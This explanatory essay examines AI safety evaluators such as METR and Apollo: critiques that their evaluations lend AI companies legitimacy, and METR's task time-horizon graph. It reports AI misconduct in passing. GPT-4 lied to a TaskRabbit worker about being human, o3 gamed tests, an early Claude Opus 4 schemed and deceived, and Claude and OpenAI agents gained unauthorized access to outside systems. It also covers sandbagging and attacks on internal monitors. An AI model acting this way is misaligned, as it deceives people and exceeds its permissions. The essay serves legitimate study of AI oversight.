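OpenAI was legally a nonprofit when the first RLHF paper appeared in 2017, but it was already trying to build AGI. By the time of InstructGPT it had a for-profit arm, and the alignment team trained its models on prompts from customers. A safety team inside such a company can turn a research result into a product within months. MIRI or Apollo Research could not have done this, because neither had a large model of its own or customers to sell it to. The outside organization most closely involved was probably Open Philanthropy, which announced a grant to OpenAI a few months before the 2017 paper.

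RLHF's history suggests that publication alone had a limited effect, though an independent group could still have published the method for companies to use. The 2017 paper was public from the start, and researchers elsewhere soon tried human feedback on translation and dialogue. Yet Habryka observed in early 2023 that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind had built Sparrow by then, but Irving led that work. The technique spread largely through people who knew how to make it work, so a nonprofit may accelerate capabilities more through staff who move to frontier labs than through its papers.

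People also moved from AI labs to safety organizations. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where Barnes started the project that later became METR.

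## Pre-deployment evaluations and the charge of lending legitimacy

METR has never trained a frontier model and takes no cash from the companies that do. Critics of METR and Apollo Research mostly accuse them of making those companies look safer than they are. They say the same of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that does similar testing. A company can gain legitimacy from an evaluation even if the evaluator saw little of the model and could not stop its launch.

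### What an evaluator does before a launch

In a typical pre-deployment evaluation, a company lets the evaluator use an unreleased model for a few days or weeks. The evaluator connects the model to a simple program that lets it run commands and work through many steps, then gives it tasks related to a particular danger. For example, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, Apollo Research tested it for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier versions from its training, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

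Much of the work is elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools and sometimes extra training until the model performs as well as it can. A model that fails because the evaluator handled it badly may succeed for someone more patient. The evaluator then writes up the results, and the company usually includes a summary in its system card, the technical document it publishes with a new model.

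An evaluator's conclusions depend on what the company shares. If the company shares an early version of a model, that version may behave differently from the one the public gets. If it shares only a version that refuses harmful requests, the tests reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. Without access to the model's private reasoning, an evaluator has trouble telling whether the model was unable to do a task or failed deliberately. A contract governs what the evaluator may publish, and the company alone decides whether to launch.

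In January 2025, METR itself argued that testing just before release comes too late for some dangers, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it in secret, and a model with bad aims could sabotage research while only the company is using it. METR still considered pre-deployment testing necessary, but wanted companies to test earlier, guard their models better and protect whistleblowers.

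### GPT-4, Claude and the word "audit"

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to METR, which was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team wanted to know whether the model could acquire money and computers, copy itself and avoid being shut down. It tested the model on smaller tasks, such as setting up a language model on a new server or running a phishing attack on a particular person. GPT-4 could do some of these but was not effective at the whole task.

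In one test, a researcher operated the website TaskRabbit on GPT-4's instructions, and the model tried to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

OpenAI described all this in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023 and was fairly candid about the limits. It wrote that ARC had not tested the final version or fine-tuned the model itself, and would need to do both to reliably judge the model OpenAI was launching. It also wrote that helping to test GPT-4 did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans to release it.

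ARC Evals worked with Anthropic on Claude in the same months. Anthropic later said the project took a lot of scientific and engineering effort on its side. One person who worked on it recalled that much of the trouble was mundane, because Anthropic was rebuilding its systems and both organizations kept changing their points of contact.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published in 2024, states that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". The GPT-4 and Claude projects were informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the launches. It also lacked the access a proper evaluation would need. A METR staff member later explained that the organization had wanted to dispel the idea that it oversaw all the labs and that it would speak up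 if anything alarming happened.

Many people in AI safety assumed that METR routinely tested models before release, though it seems to have had no special access between mid-2023 and the time of its statement. If people who closely followed these organizations overestimated METR's role, journalists and officials probably did too. A company can therefore gain legitimacy from an evaluator even if neither says anything false.

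METR's honesty also gave companies an excuse. An Anthropic employee cited METR's statement as evidence that no third party could yet perform a strong audit, and reasoned that the company could therefore hardly commit to one. A METR staff member admitted that METR was short of people, but thought the labs' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle and that Anthropic could do substantially more.

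OpenAI became less careful in its descriptions. It now says it has supported "independent evaluations" before deployment since GPT-4, a claim that covers the work METR called an informal pilot. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo provided "an additional layer of validation", but they did so after OpenAI had released the text version of the model. OpenAI used the same phrase about its o3 model in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades companies on safety.

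In April 2025, METR said that it had been given little time to test o3, that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favor, and that pre-deployment testing was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Calling METR's work "validation" suggests that it confirmed OpenAI's conclusions, but METR thought more testing effort would probably have shown o3 to be more capable.

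### Evaluations without binding rules

The 2026 essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* makes the fullest version of the charge. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and ends by suggesting that readers' money and time would be better spent on ControlAI. The author discloses this connection, and it doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is most relevant to the claim that evaluations take resources away from advocacy.

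The essay starts from Apollo's account of how its work should reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits and make companies act on worrying results. The author objects that no such regulations exist. Discovering that a model is dangerous achieves little if the company can release it anyway. The author knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked, delayed or constrained.

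The claim about regulation is nearly right for the United States and too strong for Europe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It does not require them to hire an evaluator or hold back a model that does badly in evaluations. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

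In 2023 METR promoted another way to give evaluations consequences, the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are good enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who says the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not he is right, the change supports the essay's point that a company can withdraw a voluntary rule when the rule becomes inconvenient.

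Several readers replied that the essay has the order backwards. Legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. Once evaluators have worked out their methods, a law only has to make a voluntary practice compulsory. One reader added that evaluators had often played an important part in getting laws passed and implemented, and named the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that now exist.

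That reader gave no details, but some evidence supports a link. The framework that SB 53 makes companies publish closely resembles the policies METR promoted in 2023. METR also lists among its work comments to several US agencies on AI rules and a running comparison of companies' safety policies. This makes METR's influence plausible but doesn't show that California would have passed a weaker law without it. Amodei also credits Anthropic with a key role in SB 53 and says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

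The evidence that evaluators influenced European regulation is stronger for the code than for the Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ARC Evals existed, so evaluators can't have inspired it. But the code's drafters could not sensibly have told companies to use qualified outside evaluators if there had been none.

The essay's claim that evaluations crowd out campaigning is harder to assess. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which would pay for a great deal of lobbying. But donors who like measurement may not want to fund campaigning, and some of that money might otherwise have gone to other technical research.

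### Who has to prove what

The essay also says that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely this is. The author thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before they continue. Evaluators instead let companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Nonprofits and government agencies, which rely on donations and taxes, have to do that work. UK AISI itself says that its tests cannot establish that a system is safe.

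One reader replied that evaluators didn't put the burden on people who want restrictions. In common-law countries such as the US and Britain, companies may do what the law doesn't forbid, so anyone who wants a restriction must always persuade legislators first. The reader compared AI with medicines, which American companies could once sell without proving anything about them. Congress changed this in stages, after disasters and with the help of earlier regulation.

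This is a good answer about the law, but evaluators may still affect how urgent officials think the problem is. Another reader imagined an evaluator telling an official that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe. The statement could be accurate and still leave the official too relaxed, because the next model may arrive within months. The reader concluded that evaluators might do better to share information selectively. That would be a mistake for METR, since officials would soon learn to discount its warnings, but it is reasonable to worry that accurate statements can reassure officials too much.

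METR's recent reviews of Anthropic put more of the burden on the company. Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR looks for weaknesses in the argument. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR disagreed with the reasoning, writing in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The arrangement did not oblige Anthropic to stop when METR was unconvinced.

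### Dependence on the companies

Finally, the essay argues that evaluators are not independent. AI companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and under what confidentiality terms. Insiders told the author that they would lose access if they publicly opposed the companies. The author also points out that METR's chief executive had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that two Apollo co-founders left for Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to design AI systems. The author searched the evaluators' websites for "extinction" and found two results for METR, one for Apollo and none for UK AISI.

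Readers who disagreed said that few people outside AI companies know how to test these models, and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they regulate. Some thought the essay relied on innuendo when it mentioned that the US institute's head of safety, Paul Christiano, had once shared a house with Amodei, and one pointed out that this was nine years earlier.

Gyges made a more detailed case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026). METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with ties like these. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models for research, which would otherwise cost it millions of dollars, and Anthropic can end METR's access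 at any time.

Gyges also points to METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the organization that METR came from, and Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's more recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND always meant this money for METR, but admits to having no proof. Even counting that grant, the funding argument is weaker than the points about staff numbers and access, because $10 million is a modest share of what METR has raised recently.

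METR has criticized two AI companies without losing its access, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument. It complained publicly about o3 in April 2025, and OpenAI later let it test GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access that October. Smaller groups may still be afraid to criticize companies, and outsiders can't count the criticisms that evaluators chose not to publish.

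A company may also have good reason to tolerate criticism, because an evaluator known to be tough gives it more credibility than a docile one. But if critics treat both an evaluator's silence and its criticism as proof that it lends legitimacy, the charge can't be tested. Better evidence would come from what companies, journalists and lawmakers did with the evaluators' work.

### Looking for the effects

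Some of the clearest evidence for this charge in company statements is OpenAI's talk of "validation" and Sam Altman's remark in January 2023 that outside auditors helped give him confidence to release products. In September 2026 Amodei went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for embedded evaluators such as METR to have employee-like access so they could verify that companies kept their safety commitments. He cited banking as a precedent, but bank examiners, unlike METR, have legal powers. Gyges called the comparison a malicious lie and said METR was complicit for not correcting it.

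Nine days after Gyges wrote this, Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee speaking for herself, did object to part of Amodei's language. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and publicly warned people not to expect too much from work like METR's. Cotra wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wanted evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

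Press coverage has given the charge mixed support. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, supports it by telling French readers in the headline that the company would not be able to silence its new evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the science and the field's independence. In 2023, much of the attention to ARC Evals' work went to GPT-4 lying to a TaskRabbit worker, which did little to make OpenAI look careful.

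The evidence about lawmakers is the thinnest, although it matters most. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* reports, from personal experience, that people take evaluators' silence about extinction as confirmation that the situation is not urgent. Neither that essay nor Gyges names a legislator who opposed a rule because METR or Apollo had already tested a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to fitting the charge. Companies that signed it in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge would have meant less without organizations like METR, and a government satisfied with it might feel less need to legislate. But an evaluator can also use its standing to make legislators more worried. That September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about incidents with AI agents and how to anticipate them.

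If outside findings had often delayed or changed launches, that would be strong evidence against the charge. There seems to be no public case of a company canceling or postponing a launch because of one. The nearest example came in May 2025, when Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and launched a later version in which it said it had fixed the problem. But companies keep training their models after early tests, so Anthropic might not have released the version Apollo tested even without this advice.

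Smaller changes are easier to find. METR made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments for its 2025 open models, gpt-oss, and then published an account of how OpenAI followed up. In 2025 testers at a US government center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. They found new weaknesses in both systems.

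One benefit came before METR had examined anything, because preparing transcripts for it led Anthropic to check its own work more thoroughly. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It might have discovered the gap anyway.

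### METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

During 2026 METR moved from testing single models toward reviewing how companies manage risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape the companies' control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not made it leave out information important to its conclusions.

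In the spring, Anthropic also revised its risk reports during METR's reviews. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one. METR (2026) followed the same procedure for the automated-research report that it had found unconvincing. The reviews' effect on what Anthropic told the public is clearer than any effect on how it built or released its models.

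The autumn reviews concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, bases its argument on eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic argued that its models were probably not hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

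On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

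A company could quote only the first half of this verdict. But anyone who reads the review learns that Anthropic's reassurance depends on limits that better models will remove, a point that a reviewer interested only in pleasing Anthropic would have left out.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The review was fairly limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could point out gaps in the company's argument but not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

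METR had more access for its next assessment. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. Anthropic gave up its right to veto the team's reports but kept the right to demand narrow redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive, but that METR would see this information and report its own conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

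On November 5, METR published two findings in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Companies use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions.

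The other result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

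Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing any ways it has found to make AI research faster would be a capability spillover. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid. METR had more access than in October but could show the public less of the evidence for its conclusions. Its reputation therefore matters more than it would for an ordinary scientific paper, which makes the critics' questions about friendships and funding more important.

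OpenAI made similar arrangements in mid-November 2026, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The limit on scope could matter as much as the redactions, because assessors may not be able to follow a problem into parts of the company their agreements don't cover. Choosing Goodfire will not ease the concerns in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, which had cited Apollo staff moving there as evidence against Apollo.

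| Work | What the evaluators could see | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Pre-release versions, with too little access for a proper evaluation | Everything, under confidentiality agreements |
| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review or any part of it; Anthropic held back nothing |
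| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive private data, including a private risk report | Any non-public information; Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request delays |

The evaluators' access has improved a lot since 2023, and METR can now say when a redaction affects its findings. But none of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a launch. METR agreed with Anthropic in both autumn reviews that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows how either organization would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

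The best example of an evaluator making a company look worse is METR's investigation of a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found OpenAI's own report disappointing and thought METR's revealed far more. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) cited METR's findings as proof that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky has no interest in helping OpenAI's reputation, and an evaluator without access to the company could not have given him this material.

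If METR had refused to work with the companies, they would probably have found another evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture could supply much of the legitimacy that critics accuse METR of lending, and it would have more reason than METR to keep its client happy.

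## Capability measurements that attract investment

METR's reviews of Anthropic have a small, specialist readership. Far more people know METR for its graph of the length of tasks AI models can complete, first published in March 2025. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Critics object to this wide reach because they think the graph leads investors to put more money into AI, gives developers a target, and shows them what to train their models on. Epoch AI, which also publishes measurements of AI progress, faces similar complaints.

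### How METR computes a time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, METR treats it as a 60-minute task. An AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

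chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in RLHF. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

Suppose a model succeeds in five of six attempts at a 15-minute task, three of six at a one-hour task and one of six at a four-hour task. A curve fitted to these results crosses 50% at one hour and 80% at about 18 minutes, so those are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons. One more success at the four-hour task would raise the 50% horizon to about 84 minutes. METR uses many more tasks, but few are long, so a handful of successes can still change the best models' results a lot.

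The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The time horizon also averages over very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

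| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The later values are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had enlarged its task set in January, but still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

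*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) was METR's next update, and it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The first and last rows of the table give nearly the same rate, since an increase from 59 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months means doubling every 3.7 months.

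Models did much worse at work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Witkin thinks the graph cannot be fixed. METR found many of its human testers through its employees' professional networks, paid them by the hour, and often gave them tasks outside their specialty. When METR tested some problems from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. A five-hour task on the graph might therefore take the right expert an hour.

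Defenders usually reply that such errors shift the whole curve without changing its slope. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The check could not rule out that METR had used stronger testers for harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors also reported a colleague's worry that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Errors in the times for those tasks could exaggerate or hide the speed-up in 2025.

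Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

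The gap is much larger for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used Epoch's index of AI capabilities to extrapolate METR's trend, and got an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data on its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is not quite fair, since people at work may ask an AI for things that turn out to be impossible. But an investor who reads the graph as a forecast of how much office work AI can take over is probably expecting far too much.

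These criticisms don't clear METR of attracting money to AI. An exaggerated graph can do that as well as an accurate one.

### Sequoia's bet on the curve

The essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) makes the fullest case against the graph. Its author wrote one of the tasks in METR's collection and admires most of METR's work, but is "less proud" of having worked on general capability tests after seeing how people used the results.

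The main evidence is a January 2026 article by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, one of the best-known venture capital firms. They wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks, and they cited METR for a doubling time of about seven months. They extended the curve to predict agents that could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The author reasons that venture capitalists follow one another, so METR's graph has probably brought more money into AI.

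The article shows a major investor using METR's work to promote AI. It is weaker evidence that the graph changed anyone's decision, because Sequoia had already invested in OpenAI and had reason to publicize a trend that favored its existing bets. The article's dates were cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, so one more doubling would have reached a full working day by the middle of 2026. Forecasting this for 2028 makes sense only if "reliably" means succeeding much more than half the time. Grady and Huang could also have chosen a steeper curve. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically.

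The rest of the evidence is mostly anecdotal. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in November 2025, at least partly as a joke, that METR's graph had become "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". An article in The Atlantic used the graph as evidence that AI was not a bubble. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that chief executives had made radical changes of strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, but it didn't establish that they would have decided differently without METR. One critic suspected that the graph had influenced large investments but admitted to never having been in the boardrooms.

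The graph can explain only part of the boom. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, in January 2025, two months before METR published anything about time horizons. Investors can also see how fast AI companies' sales are growing.

A 1% rise in AI investment would be about $5 billion a year at the five largest spenders alone. If METR's graph caused a rise that large, it brought advanced AI forward by about three days, at the rate implied by Paul Christiano's estimates for ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka gives more weight to money that goes toward AGI, which would raise the estimate to one or two weeks. No one has shown or ruled out an effect as large as 1%.

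METR's newer work might influence investors more, because it concerns particular companies. Its November 2026 study found that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That is alarming to a safety researcher but may sound like a competitive advantage to someone considering Anthropic's shares. Newsroom America mentions the study alongside Anthropic's recent, very successful stock market launch, but no evidence yet connects the study to the share price.

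### The comparison with Moore's law

Journalists and METR itself have compared the time horizon with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that the comparison is apt for a worrying reason. Moore said in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies that feared falling behind the curve invested enough to keep up with it. On this view, METR's graph partly causes the progress it records, even if no lab trains on METR's tasks or tries to score well on them.

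A reader replying to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* on a forum pointed out that the graph could not have affected any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because METR published it after those models came out. This is a strong point about the original trend, which covers six years when AI companies had no such curve to follow. Greenblatt's figures also show the doubling time shortening in 2024, before METR published the graph.

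The reader's other argument, that the trend resembles a law of physics because it follows from scaling, is weaker. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power and data that go into it, but people decide how much to spend on those. If they spend more because of a graph, horizons will grow faster even though the scaling laws stay the same.

Moore's law was probably self-fulfilling because chipmaking needs so much coordination. The makers of lithography machines, chemicals and design software all have to be ready for the same generation of chips, and Moore's law gave them a shared schedule. A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, argued that companies can't plan around time horizons in the same way. Nobody can design a training run to produce a 16-hour horizon the way an engineer can design a factory for a particular transistor size.

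### Have companies made it a target?

The same staff member also made a broader defense, arguing that AI companies already believed AI might soon improve itself and were openly trying to make that happen, but the public didn't believe it. The public therefore learned much more from the published trend than the companies did. If the graph had mainly sped up AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and companies would be promising 16-hour horizons by the second quarter in their roadmaps.

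This defense has held up fairly well so far. No such roadmap seems to have become public. An employee of a frontier lab replied in the same discussion that customers don't know or care about benchmark results. The employee said the lab cared about long tasks and automating AI research, but not because of METR. Both people had an interest in saying this, but lab leaders had been talking about automating AI research long before March 2025.

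Companies have adopted METR's time horizon measure, though. When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said current models had a time horizon of about five hours and that he expected it to grow quickly. Naam found that by November 2026, OpenAI and Google were publishing estimates of the length of task their models could handle in the companies' own research. These companies are using a unit METR popularized to track progress toward a goal they already had. This is less than setting targets in that unit, but a unit that managers see every month can become a target later, and companies would have little reason to publish an internal target if they had one.

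As precautions, METR kept many tasks private, published no leaderboard, and did not color the models on the graph by company. The staff member thought stronger measures, such as releasing numbers less often or seeking less publicity, were unattractive for now but might make sense later.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which weakens one part of this defense. The staff member had said that METR was unlikely to push models past a danger threshold in the near term, because models had misbehaved somewhat less than expected as they became better agents.

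### Showing developers what to train on

Most of METR's medium-length tasks come from a collection called HCAST, and the paper that introduced HCAST describes them all. In December 2025 a researcher who also studies long tasks explained how a company could exploit this. Only 14 tasks in METR's original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were then improving. Many HCAST tasks of similar length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could buy similar exercises from a data vendor and train a model on them, and one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen the model's measured horizon.

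The researcher didn't accuse any company of doing so. OpenAI had said it was training its coding models on these skills, and it could sell those models regardless of what METR measured.

Exposure to the tasks themselves may already be a problem, because models may have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families (groups of tasks with the same structure) that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and in ten more the tasks were public but the solutions weren't.

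But a model that has memorized an answer isn't more capable, so this would mislead readers of the graph without bringing advanced AI any closer. METR's tasks could speed up AI only if training on similar ones taught models a general skill that developers would otherwise have been slower to teach. That is unlikely for programming, because developers already train models on many tasks that a computer can score, and according to the note by one of the paper's main authors, it is hard for METR to build more realistic tasks than the labs do.

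METR's newer tasks carry more risk of this kind. Reinforcement learning works less well on problems such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If METR found a reliable way to score research judgment, it would have a better measure of danger, but developers might also have a new way to train models to improve their judgment.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

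Companies have to guess what the private tasks in METR's benchmark look like, but OpenAI received most of the problems and solutions in Epoch's FrontierMath.

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI said its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the project.

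Many of the mathematicians hadn't known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. Some said they might not have taken part if they had, and outsiders asked whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, answered in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors and called the lack of openness a mistake. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

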